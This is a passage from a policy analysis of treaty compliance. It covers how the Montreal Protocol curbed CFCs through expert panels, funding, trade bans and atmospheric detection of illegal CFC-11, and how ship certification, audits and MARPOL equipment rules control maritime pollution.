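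The Protocol requires its parties to review the limits at least every four years, with advice from panels of experts. For the first review, in 1989, the technology panel recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs as well as from those that made them. Separate committees covered refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons. Each went through the products in its field, asked what could replace the chemical in each one, and estimated how soon factories could switch. Members served as technical experts, not as representatives of their employers. Their companies could still benefit from taking part, because they faced cuts anyway and their engineers could learn how others had solved the same problem.

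The panel concluded that by 2000 the world could cut its use of the five controlled CFCs by more than 95%. In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption in developed countries by 2000. A second report, in 1991, found that countries could eliminate virtually all use between 1995 and 1997, and the parties moved the deadline to 1996.

Parson credits this kind of assessment with ending the earlier deadlock. An industry lobby could hardly dismiss conclusions that engineers from its own member companies had helped write. Falkner gives the panel less credit, since the large producers had already committed themselves by 1989 and, in his view, the panel confirmed what insiders knew. But many user industries had made no commitment, and governments can't base a limit on what insiders know privately. The panel made that knowledge public for each use.

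The same method can also favour the industry. In 1995 the panel found that phasing out HCFCs earlier was technically feasible but too expensive, because existing equipment would outlast the proposed date. The parties then allowed developed countries to keep servicing that equipment until 2030, and environmental groups complained that producers had got what they wanted.

### Paying for the change in developing countries

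Factories in developing countries had far less to gain from the market for CFC substitutes, because large companies in rich countries held the technology and governments rejected proposals to force them to license it. Developing countries also objected that rich countries had consumed more than 80% of the CFCs. In 1990 the parties therefore agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which developed countries pay into. An executive committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries decides how to spend the money.

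The Fund pays "incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on new equipment and saves $200,000 in running costs as a result, the Fund may pay $800,000. An agreed list sets out which costs qualify, such as converting a plant, retraining its workers, paying for patents or retiring equipment early. The committee refused to pay for plants installed after July 1995, to avoid rewarding companies for building more capacity. *Technological Change Production Sector Under Montreal Protocol* (2015), by the American climate policy institute C2ES, recommended using the same list as the basis for an agreement on HFCs.

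Unlike a refrigerator maker that converts its factory, a CFC producer that closes its factory loses its product altogether. In 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end all their CFC production by 2010. China's annual ceiling started at about 45,000 tonnes, so its payment was roughly $3,300 per tonne of annual output. The money arrived in instalments. Each country had to keep production below a ceiling that fell every year and let independent auditors, arranged by the World Bank, check its plants. Both governments accepted that they could not ask for more money for the same closures. Chinese producers had to dismantle the lines they closed. Some Indian plants could make either CFCs or HCFC-22 on the same line, so auditors had to check which one they were making.

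Both countries stopped ahead of schedule, China in 2007 and India in 2008, apart from small quantities for inhalers. The International Science Council reports that all 142 developing countries had phased out CFCs and halons by 2010. This can't be attributed entirely to the payments, since the treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it.

### Wanting rules, wanting the same rules, and giving up

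In 1986, DuPont expected some form of regulation and preferred a single international limit to a tougher American one that spared its competitors. Support of this kind may disappear if the threat of national legislation does. In 1991, after investing heavily in substitutes, DuPont wanted stricter rules than it would otherwise face, and its executives urged EPA to phase out CFCs faster. The French producer Atochem merely dropped its opposition to the treaty. It fought the terms until the negotiations ended and declared its support once governments had signed.

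The same company can hold different positions on different chemicals. While DuPont was preparing to give up CFCs, it hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, and in 1990 it asked Congress not to restrict them.

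## Trade bans on non-members and the detection of illegal production

A company could escape national limits by making CFCs in a country outside the treaty and shipping them back. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol blocks this by restricting trade between parties and non-parties, which also gives governments a reason to join. It does much less to stop a company that cheats inside a member country.

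### How Article 4 works

The 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 4* required each party to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, which meant by January 1990. A factory in a non-party country would then lose its customers in every country that had joined.

The original rules on exports were weaker. From 1993 developing countries could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Developed countries could, but a clause printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), stopped them from subtracting those exports when they calculated their consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-12, imported none and sold 30 tonnes to a non-party would have a consumption of 70 tonnes in 1992 but 100 tonnes in 1993. If its limit were 80 tonnes, it would then have to cut production or find buyers in countries that had joined. The parties later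 replaced this arrangement, and UNEP's current version of *Article 4* bans all exports of these chemicals to non-parties from 1993.

The next stage covered products that contain the chemicals. In 1991 the parties drew up a list that included refrigerators, car air conditioners, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers and insulation panels. Any party that did not object to the list had to ban imports of those products from non-parties within a year after the list took effect. A refrigerator maker in a non-party could therefore lose its foreign markets even if it had never sold CFCs separately.

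The treaty also told the parties to consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a circuit board how it was cleaned. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat records a decision on the question from the parties' fifth meeting, in 1993, and the parties never adopted the ban.

Parties must also discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and must not subsidise exports of equipment that would help non-parties make CFCs. These rules exempt equipment for recycling or destroying CFCs and technology for making substitutes.

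A non-party can avoid the bans if it submits data showing that it already follows the treaty's limits and trade rules, and the parties agree that it fully complies. A country that has joined the Protocol still counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. When the London Amendment added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals, an official British note by the Global Atmosphere Division warned that parties which neither ratified the amendment nor sent in the required data by May 1993 would face a ban on trade in those chemicals. Each amendment therefore creates its own pressure to join. For HFCs, that pressure is still years away, because the Kigali Amendment's ban on trade with non-parties doesn't start until 2033.

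### Barrett's argument about joining

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, thinks these bans did much to bring countries into the treaty. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) starts from the problem that every country benefits from a healthy ozone layer whether or not it helps to protect it. Each would prefer that the others pay, so all may do too little, which economists call a prisoners' dilemma. Since no state can be forced to join a treaty, the treaty has to make joining worthwhile.

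Trade bans change the choice because staying outside becomes more expensive as membership grows. Suppose that complying would cost a country $10 million more than it would gain from its own cuts, and that it would lose $0.5 million in trade with each member. With ten members, staying outside costs it only $5 million, so it stays out. With more than 20, it does better by joining. In general, if c is the net cost of complying, p is the trade lost per member and n is the number of members, the country joins when

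n × p > c.

A ban on trade with non-members turns the decision to join a treaty into a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. Such a game can have two stable outcomes, with either almost every country joining or almost none. A treaty therefore needs enough members to make joining worthwhile for the rest. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 states had ratified it and they accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the substances it controlled. Because large markets matter more than small ones, the number of members is only a rough guide to whether a treaty has reached that point.

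The argument holds only if outsiders would lose more from the bans than they would spend on complying, enough important trading partners are already members, and outsiders believe that members will carry out the threat. If outsiders believe it, members may rarely have to impose the bans. Barrett applies the same reasoning to countries that join and then break the rules, since a punishment severe enough to keep a country from leaving should also deter a smaller breach.

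### Whether the bans explain the membership

Cutting off trade usually hurts the country that does it as well as the target, and Barrett accepts that severe sanctions are often less credible for that reason. The threat was more credible for CFCs because banning imports protected both members' factories and the ozone layer. If members had cut their own output while outsiders could still sell to them, production would have moved abroad, a problem known as trade leakage. Members' factories would have lost business, and the ozone layer would have gained little.

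Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that the threat of trade restrictions was enough and that members never imposed them. Taken literally, this seems too strong, because the import ban became a legal duty in 1990, when many countries had yet to join. But no major trading country stayed outside for long. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, before the product ban took effect.

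The effect of the bans is hard to separate from that of the Multilateral Fund. The trade rules were in the treaty from 1987, yet China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay for the transition. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) says the Fund attracted China and that India worried about depending on richer countries for technology. The timing suggests that the Fund did more than the bans to bring the two countries in, but the bans may also have played a part, since the product ban was approaching at the same time. Rabe (2026) treats both the Fund and the bans as supporting the treaty's timetables.

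Barrett thinks the bans worked together with the payments, which made joining attractive to poor countries and made it fair to threaten them with sanctions. But he points out that something must then keep rich countries paying. The best test of the bans alone would be a country that faced them and was offered no money. Rich countries fit that description, but many had other reasons to join. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* explains American support for the ozone treaty, and opposition to the Kyoto Protocol on climate, by the costs and benefits of each to the United States. On that view, the United States, the ozone treaty's most important member, would have joined without the threat of trade bans.

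The bans may also conflict with world trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids import bans and requires members to treat each other's goods equally. In 2000 Barrett thought it "pretty obvious" that the ozone measures discriminated between countries. The main defence is that the GATT allows measures that protect health or conserve natural resources, provided that a country doesn't apply them arbitrarily or as disguised protection for its industry. The exemption for non-parties that follow the ozone rules supports this defence, because it makes a country's conduct matter more than whether it has joined the treaty. Nobody had brought a complaint when Barrett wrote, and every state has since joined the original treaty, so no non-party remains to bring one. The question could return in 2033 if some countries still haven't accepted the limits on HFCs.

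The ozone bans are also easier to operate than similar measures on climate would be. Customs officers can test a cylinder for CFCs, but making almost any product emits some greenhouse gases, and two identical products may have been made with very different emissions. Barrett therefore doubts that one set of trade sanctions could enforce a general climate treaty. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, which he co-wrote, recommends separate agreements for individual industries, with access to trade tied to each.

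### Smuggling and licences

Bans on trade with non-members don't stop traders from lying to customs. In the mid-1990s, the American tax on CFCs added about $160 to the price of a 30-pound cylinder of CFC-12, which millions of American cars used in their air conditioners. Developing countries could still make the chemical legally, and Russian factories were still producing it. A smuggler could therefore buy it cheaply abroad and undercut legal sellers in the United States.

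One of the best ways to smuggle new CFCs was to label them as recycled, because the treaty's limits did not count trade in used CFCs and clean recycled CFC-12 is chemically almost the same as new CFC-12. Smugglers also declared new gas as another chemical or claimed that it was only passing through on its way to Latin America. American officials in Miami said that CFCs were second only to drugs in the value of goods smuggled through the port. Estimates of the total smuggled ran to 10,000 tonnes a year or more, but these were rough because customs records don't show undetected smuggling.

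In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added Article 4B, which requires each party to license imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed controlled chemicals. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes licensing as mandatory for trade in these chemicals. A licence gives customs officers a document to check and lets governments compare records. If India licenses 50 tonnes for export to Mexico and Mexico records only 10 tonnes arriving, the other 40 tonnes have to be accounted for. Licensing works best against false paperwork. It can't catch goods that cross a border with no paperwork, or chemicals made and used in the same country.

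### What happened when Russia missed the deadline

After the Soviet Union ended, Russia had several CFC factories and little money to replace them. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline and asked for more time. Its case went to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties from different regions that examines compliance and recommends what to do.

The committee relies mainly on governments' own reports. According to the Stimson Center, a country can admit difficulty and ask for help or a grace period, while public criticism puts pressure on it to comply. The parties have also agreed on a list of possible responses, from assistance to formal cautions to suspending a country's rights under the treaty. A party that lost its trading rights would be in much the same position as a non-party.

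The parties did not suspend Russia. They recommended international help with its phase-out and asked it to restrict CFC exports, except to some former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the export restrictions. Barrett still sees the case as a successful trade threat, though "more implicit than explicit". But the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, also gave Russia money, and a group of donor governments paid to close its factories. Production stopped at the end of 2000, nearly five years late. Both the money and the threat gave Russia a reason to stop production, so we can't tell from this case whether either alone would have been enough.

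The 1997 amendment also made a general rule for such cases. According to the text published by the University of Oregon, a party that still makes a chemical for its own market after the deadline, despite trying to stop, must ban exports of used, recycled and reclaimed supplies of it. The ban doesn't apply to exports for destruction, or where the parties have agreed that the production is for essential uses. Without this rule, such a country could sell its recycled stock abroad and make new CFCs to replace it.

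### The unexpected rise in CFC-11

Scientists, rather than customs or government reports, uncovered the most serious known case of illegal production, which involved CFC-11. Manufacturers had used the gas mainly to make insulating foam, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Because old foam leaks the gas slowly, scientists expected emissions to continue but to fall. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that emissions had risen instead.

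The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures the gas at remote sites, far from factories. From 2002 to 2012, its average concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0. To turn this into an estimate of emissions, scientists need to know how fast sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys the gas:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total amount in the air.

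Suppose the air holds 5.75 million tonnes of the gas and 1/57.5 of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 35,000, emissions must have been 65,000. Using a more detailed version of this calculation, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016. Average annual emissions therefore rose by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

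The slower fall might also have come from changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it. The researchers tested this with two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere and concluded that such changes could account for up to half of the estimated increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which happened in the models only when emissions rose.

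Air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested where the CFC-11 was coming from. The observatory receives some air from East Asia in autumn. After 2012, samples with more CFC-11 also tended to contain more HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial chemicals that East Asia emits in large amounts. CFC-11 had not followed this pattern before.

Old foam was an unlikely explanation, because the CFC-11 in existing products, about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008, would have had to start leaking much faster. Demolishing old buildings should have raised emissions slowly, and first in rich countries, but American emissions had been falling. Accidental production during the manufacture of other chemicals seemed too small. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

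### From East Asia to foam factories

Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the location of the emissions using stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to industrial areas to detect individual plumes of pollution. They used computer models and weather data to trace where the air had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions best fit the measurements. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012 (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). Most of the increase came from in or around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

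That is a little over half of the central estimate for the global rise, but both figures have wide margins of error. The rest may have come from regions that no station could observe well. The Conversation (2019) notes that the study exposed gaps in the networks that detect regional emissions. The measurements also don't show how much CFC-11 factories made. Much of the gas was still in the foam, so production was probably well above the extra emissions.

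In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a British campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers and reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. Some said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. Limits on HCFC-141b, the usual replacement, were also making it scarcer. Journalists at the New York Times found similar evidence in Shandong. The admissions showed that the practice was widespread among the companies EIA contacted, but not how much CFC-11 each had used or who had made it.

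China inspected foam factories, closed some illegal production sites and strengthened its monitoring. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province convicted a foam company of using CFC-11. But the quantities that Chinese officials reported finding were much smaller than the atmospheric estimates, so the officials probably found only part of the trade.

Global CFC-11 emissions then fell quickly, and by 2019 they were back near their 2008–2012 average, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*, which attributes about 60% of the fall to eastern China. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimated that the region emitted about 10,000 (± 3,000) tonnes a year less in 2019 than in 2014–2017.

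Park and colleagues also measured CFC-12, which factories often make alongside CFC-11, and carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Emissions of both had been higher than expected after 2013 and began to fall a year or two before those of CFC-11. This is good evidence that factories in the region were making CFC-11, not just using it in foam. The earlier fall also suggests that production may have started to decline before the 2018 paper appeared, so the publicity and inspections that followed may not fully explain the decline.

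The episode probably won't delay the ozone layer's recovery by much, provided production has stopped. Still, the increase began around 2013, and scientists did not publish the finding until 2018. The University of Bristol reported in 2021 that the parties were working to extend measurements to more regions.

Rigby told Eos that the signal spreads out as air moves away from a source. From a station hundreds of kilometres away, two factories in the same province can look like one source, and a leaking foam plant can look like a leaking chemical plant. Atmospheric measurements can therefore show that official figures are wrong and roughly where a government should look, but a prosecutor still needs samples, invoices or witnesses to connect the gas to a company.

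### Leaks that the production limits don't count

Some emissions come from factories that may legally make or use the chemicals as feedstock, which the treaty leaves out of its production total. Western and colleagues (2023), in *Global increase of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020*, found rising emissions of five less common CFCs. They thought leaks from HFC manufacture probably explained part of the increase for three of them, but the source of the other two was unclear. Air measurements can't be used to distinguish permitted feedstock from illegal production of the same chemical, so excluding feedstock from the total makes cheating harder to identify.

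Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could destroy HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and sell the reductions as credits to richer countries. Barrett cites estimates by Michael Wara that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more HCFC-22. Wara estimated that dealing with the gas directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

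HFC-23 emissions have continued despite the Kigali Amendment's duty to destroy the gas. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam et al., 2024) estimates that global emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023. The 2023 figure was still about five times the amount that countries' reports had implied for 2021. Emissions from eastern China were also well above the reported figures. Other industrial sources might explain a little of the gap, but the more likely explanation is that some factories destroyed less than they reported.

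With a factory's cooperation, scientists can measure its emissions much more precisely. Rust and colleagues (2024) released a known amount of a harmless tracer gas at a fluorochemical plant in the Netherlands and measured both the tracer and HFC-23 downwind. Because the two gases travelled together, the researchers could calculate the plant's emissions from their ratio. A company hiding illegal production would be unlikely to allow this.

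## Ship certificates and required equipment

A ship can't legally trade without certificates showing that it meets the SOLAS and MARPOL rules, so its owner has to let surveyors aboard. An official who suspects a factory of making CFCs, by contrast, has to find a way inside. The flag state is responsible for ship surveys and certificates. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which would tighten the EU's rules for flag states, calls their control of ships the first line of defence in maritime safety, ahead of inspections in foreign ports.

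### From a rule to a certificate

Suppose the Greek-owned tanker that flies Liberia's flag is new and carries 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Oily water, called bilge water, collects at the bottom of its engine room. Under MARPOL, the crew may pump this water into the sea only after an oily water separator has cut its oil content to 15 parts per million or less. Liberian law makes this rule binding on the owner. Before the tanker enters service, a surveyor checks that the separator is an approved type, that it works, and that the pipes around it match the approved drawings. The owner then receives an International Oil Pollution Prevention Certificate, with a supplement that lists the ship's tanks and equipment.

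The tanker's other main certificates depend on similar surveys.

| Certificate | Treaty | What surveyors examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Construction | SOLAS | Hull, engines, steering and electrical systems |
| Safety Equipment | SOLAS | Lifeboats, fire-fighting gear and navigation equipment |
| Safety Radio | SOLAS | Radios for distress calls |
| Load Line | Load Lines Convention, 1966 | How deep the ship may sit in the water, and whether its openings keep water out |
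| Oil Pollution Prevention | MARPOL | Cargo and ballast tanks, separator and oil monitors |

The ship must pass regular surveys to keep its certificates for the full five years. If the tanker's certificates date from March 2025, a surveyor must return within three months of each March anniversary. The survey in the second or third year is more thorough, and by March 2030 the ship needs a full renewal survey. As a tanker ages, surveyors must take more measurements of its steel to check how much has corroded.

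If a surveyor finds that the tanker no longer matches its certificate, the owner must repair it, and the flag state should withdraw the certificate if the owner refuses. The certificate also lapses if the owner misses a survey or moves the ship to another flag. The flag state must then keep the ship from sailing. Even if it does not, charterers may refuse to hire the ship, insurers may refuse to cover it, and foreign ports may detain it. A tanker that earns $40,000 a day loses $1.2 million in a month without work, more than many pollution fines.

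### Surveyors paid by the owner

Ships need surveys all over the world, and few governments employ enough surveyors to carry them out. A flag state may therefore delegate the work to a recognised organisation, usually a classification society. Insurers set up the first classification societies in the eighteenth century to judge the condition of ships. Today the societies publish technical standards for hulls and machinery and certify ships that meet them as "in class". The same society often checks a ship against both its own standards and the treaties, sometimes in a single visit.

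The European Commission points out that no state has to use these organisations, though almost all EU members do. A state that delegates the surveys remains responsible for them, so it has to check the organisations' work and inspect some ships itself. Governments do this to varying degrees.

The shipowner chooses a society from those that the flag state accepts, and pays its fees. This creates a conflict of interest, because a society that insists on expensive repairs may lose the owner to a competitor. Societies also have a reason to be strict, because their certificates are of little use if insurers and charterers stop trusting them, but a careless survey may not come to light for years. Some of that trust had already gone when the trade magazine Maritime Reporter (1992) described a widespread feeling that people could no longer rely on the societies to certify only seaworthy ships. The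 magazine also complained that there were too many surveys and that many were duplicates.

### The Erika and the Prestige

The tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It was 24 years old, flew Malta's flag and had valid certificates. That November, a surveyor from the Italian classification society RINA had noted corrosion but let the ship keep sailing, with further checks due in January.

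French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, and two men responsible for owning and managing it. RINA argued that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts because it had acted on Malta's behalf. France's highest court rejected this defence in 2012. If RINA had won on this point, the victims could have sued neither the state that delegated the surveys nor the company that carried them out.

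In November 2002, a storm off north-west Spain damaged the Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker under the Bahamian flag. Spain ordered it away from the coast, and six days later it broke apart and sank, spilling about 63,000 tonnes of fuel oil. Its classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), had surveyed major repairs in China in 2001 and inspected the ship again in May 2002. Spain sued ABS in New York for around $1 billion and lost. In 2012 an appeals court held that Spain had too little evidence that ABS had been reckless.

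Both ships had a full set of certificates, so a certificate doesn't guarantee a sound hull. It is harder to show that the owners' fees influenced the surveyors. A large tanker has a huge area of steel inside its tanks, much of it difficult to reach, so even an honest surveyor can miss corrosion. People still disagree about what caused the damage to the Prestige and whether the ship would have survived in a sheltered harbour.

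Courts have also disagreed about whether societies should pay for their mistakes. In 1995 Britain's highest court rejected a claim by cargo owners against a society whose surveyor had let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the judges saw no good reason to disturb the established balance of rights between cargo owners and shipowners. Shipowners can limit what they pay, but a society could not have done so. Lord Steyn, one of the judges, also expected that societies would buy more insurance if they were held liable, and would try to pass the cost to shipowners. This reasoning makes some sense for cargo owners, who can insure their goods, but less for people on a polluted coast, who had no contract with anyone on the ship.

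After the Erika sank, the EU tightened its rules for classification societies. They must be independent of shipowners and shipbuilders, although shipowners still pay for the surveys, and they must not depend heavily on one commercial client. A 2009 regulation allows the Commission to fine them.

### A certificate for the company

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crew had failed to close the doors, but the public inquiry also blamed the company's managers, who had dismissed requests for a warning light on the bridge. A hull survey would not have found this problem.

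IMO responded with the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which SOLAS made compulsory for tankers and passenger ships in 1998 and for most other cargo ships in 2002. The Code applies to the company responsible for operating the ship, which may be a hired manager rather than the owner. This matters because the registered owner is often a company with one ship and no staff.

The operating company must write down its safety procedures, state who is responsible for what, prepare for emergencies, and report and correct failures. It must also appoint a "designated person" ashore who has direct access to its top managers, so that a captain's warning can reach them without going through people whose budgets would suffer from it.

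Auditors check the safety management system in the company's offices and aboard each ship. The company receives a Document of Compliance, which auditors verify every year, and each ship receives a Safety Management Certificate. If the company loses its Document of Compliance, the certificates of the ships it covers also become invalid. A company that manages 30 tankers could therefore lose the right to operate all of them because of failures in one office.

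The Code's weakness is that auditors rely mostly on documents and interviews, and a company can keep good files while running bad ships. The Erika's managers had the required ISM certificate when the ship sank. But the Code makes it harder for managers to claim they knew nothing about a problem, because there should be a record of who reported it and what the company did.

### How IMO audits flag states

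Flag states supervise the companies and the surveyors, and IMO audits the flag states. Its Member State Audit Scheme, which became compulsory in 2016, examines whether a government has passed and enforces the necessary laws, and how it supervises its recognised organisations. The auditors come from other governments but work on IMO's behalf.

In August, IMO (2026) announced the end of the first compulsory audit cycle, which covered 168 member states, or 94% by its own count. The cycle was supposed to take seven years but took about ten. The next one starts in July 2027 and may last up to nine years, under a framework that IMO (2025) adopted in December 2025.

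The new framework asks states to keep information about their laws and enforcement up to date on an online platform. IMO will use it to decide how closely to examine each state. A state qualifies for a shorter visit if it averages at least 70% on three measures:

- the share of its treaty obligations that it reports meeting;
- the share of its answers to a questionnaire that indicate compliance;
- the share of problems from earlier audits that it has corrected.

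A state with scores of 85%, 80% and 45% averages 70%, so it qualifies even though it has corrected fewer than half of the earlier problems. Auditors must still cover the areas where those problems remain. The framework also provides for checks on the information states submit, but two of the three scores start from a government's account of its own performance.

The audited state also has much control over the audit. It gets at least 18 months' notice, must agree to the audit team's members, and must consent before the team extends a shorter audit to new areas. It has up to three years to correct any problems the auditors find. The European Commission notes that IMO has no enforcement powers. It therefore proposed writing IMO's standard for flag states into EU law, which would let the Commission take a member state to court for falling short. The EU adopted the change in 2024.

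All member states receive the main reports on each audit, including the final report and the plan for corrections. The public can read them only if the audited state agrees before the audit begins, so a government that expects a bad result can refuse from the start. IMO's *Council, 134th session (C 134), 7 to 11 July 2025* (2025) records that the Council, IMO's governing body between assemblies, encouraged states to allow publication. Under the new framework, the public will see a graphic of how fully each state has carried out IMO's standard, whether or not the state allows publication of the reports. The graphic might embarrass a weak flag state, but an insurer or a journalist would need the full report to learn what is wrong.

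### Discharge limits and required equipment

MARPOL limits how much oil crews may discharge and requires owners to install certain equipment. Both kinds of rule aim to reduce the oil that tankers used to dump on ordinary voyages. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) explains that about 0.4% of a crude cargo stuck to the inside of the tanks after delivery. The crew then washed the tanks with seawater and filled some of them with more seawater as ballast, the weight that keeps an empty ship stable. Before reaching the next port, they pumped the oily mixture overboard. Tankers released at least a million tonnes of oil a year in this way.

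The treaty limited these discharges in three ways. Within 50 miles of a coast, a tanker could release only water that left no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage, it could release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a tanker that carried 100,000 tonnes, the residue was 400 tonnes and the voyage limit was 6.7 tonnes, so the crew had to keep more than 98% of the residue aboard. They could do this by letting the oil and water separate in a tank, draining off the water and loading the next cargo on top of the oil.

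The equipment rules required segregated ballast tanks, crude-oil washing or both, depending on the tanker's age. Segregated ballast tanks have their own pipes and pumps and never carry oil, so the ballast stays clean. Crude-oil washing rinses the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil during unloading, and most of the residue goes ashore with the rest of the oil. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast, and later ones needed both.

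Oil and shipping companies preferred the discharge limits because they were cheaper. Segregated ballast added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules as well, and accepted them largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more.

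### Why owners obeyed the equipment rules

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found far higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. By 1991, well over 90% of tankers in each age group had the equipment the treaty required. The evidence on discharges was less direct. It included oil-company surveys from the 1970s, in which tankers on average released much more than the limit per voyage, and independently owned ships exceeded it by the most.

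Captains broke a rule that could save $17,000 a voyage because the savings went to whoever owned the oil. Independent shipowners carried other people's cargo for a fee, so keeping the residue meant extra work for someone else's benefit. The oil companies liked the voyage limit partly because it would make these owners stop throwing oil away.

Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules. Missing equipment was much easier to detect than an illegal discharge. An inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had separate ballast tanks, but discharges happened at sea, often unseen. A pilot who spotted an oil slick still had to connect it to a ship and show that the ship had exceeded its limit. In principle, inspectors at a loading port could catch a tanker that arrived with suspiciously clean tanks, but oil-exporting countries had little reason to delay their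 customers' ships.

The penalties differed too. A port state could detain a tanker without the right equipment, while a ship that discharged more than 60 litres of oil per mile could be prosecuted only in the courts of its flag state. Enforcing the equipment rules also cost governments little, because surveyors were already inspecting ships for other certificates.

Above all, the equipment rules stopped violations before they happened. An owner needed a shipyard, a classification society and an insurer to build, approve and cover an illegal tanker before it could enter service, whereas a captain could break the discharge limits just by giving an order. The same issue arises in proposals for regulating AI, since an inspector can count computer chips more easily than watch how a company uses them.

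Mitchell's comparison is unusually good because both sets of rules came from one treaty and covered the same countries over the same years. But it compares owning equipment with using it. This matters little for segregated ballast, since a crew has no reason to put seawater in the cargo tanks when the ship has separate ones, but crude-oil washing reduces pollution only if the crew does it properly. Crude-oil washing also recovers valuable oil, so some owners might have installed it without a treaty. Segregated ballast brought the owner no economic benefit, so it is the better test.

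American power may also explain part of the difference. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how the United States replaced Britain as the leading advocate of stricter rules, which it wanted much more strongly than Britain had, and how it had more influence over other states. The United States had pushed for equipment rules in particular, and tanker owners could hardly ignore its ports. The same rules might have produced lower compliance with a weaker state behind them, though Mitchell is probably right that even a powerful state would have struggled to police discharges on the open sea.

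### Magic pipes

The bilge water rule depends on crews using the required equipment. The National Academies explain that on ships above 10,000 gross tons, an alarm should sound and the discharge should stop if its oil content reaches 15 parts per million. Running the separator takes time and maintenance, and disposing of the waste in port costs money, so some crews pump the oily water straight into the sea through a makeshift connection known as a "magic pipe".

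In a U.S. Department of Justice case, Coast Guard officers found during a routine inspection that the crew of the bulk carrier ASL Singapore had used a portable pump and a flexible hose. The ship had the required separator, but the shipping news site gCaptain reports that it went unused for the chief engineer's whole time aboard, from at least October 2023 until the ship called at New Orleans in February 2024.

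The crew of the container ship MSC Samira III bypassed the required equipment in two ways, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case*. In the summer of 2024 they moved oily water into the sewage tank and discharged it from there. Later they ran fresh water through the separator's oil monitor, which then registered clean water while oil went into the sea. Coast Guard officers inspected the ship in Philadelphia in early January 2025 and detained it for other defects, but discovered the discharges only when it returned later that month. The ship's manager and owner paid $1.75 million in fines.

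Regulators have tried to prevent such tricks with further equipment rules. A MARPOL amendment in a compendium by the Marine Mammal Commission bans direct overboard connections from tanks that hold oily sludge, except for a standard fitting for sending it ashore. The ban prevents the use of a fixed pipe but can't stop someone from using a hose. Under US rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, a reading of no more than 15 parts per million from an approved monitor is enough to establish that a ship's ballast is clean. This saves officials from arguing over each discharge, but it also rewards a crew that can falsify the reading.

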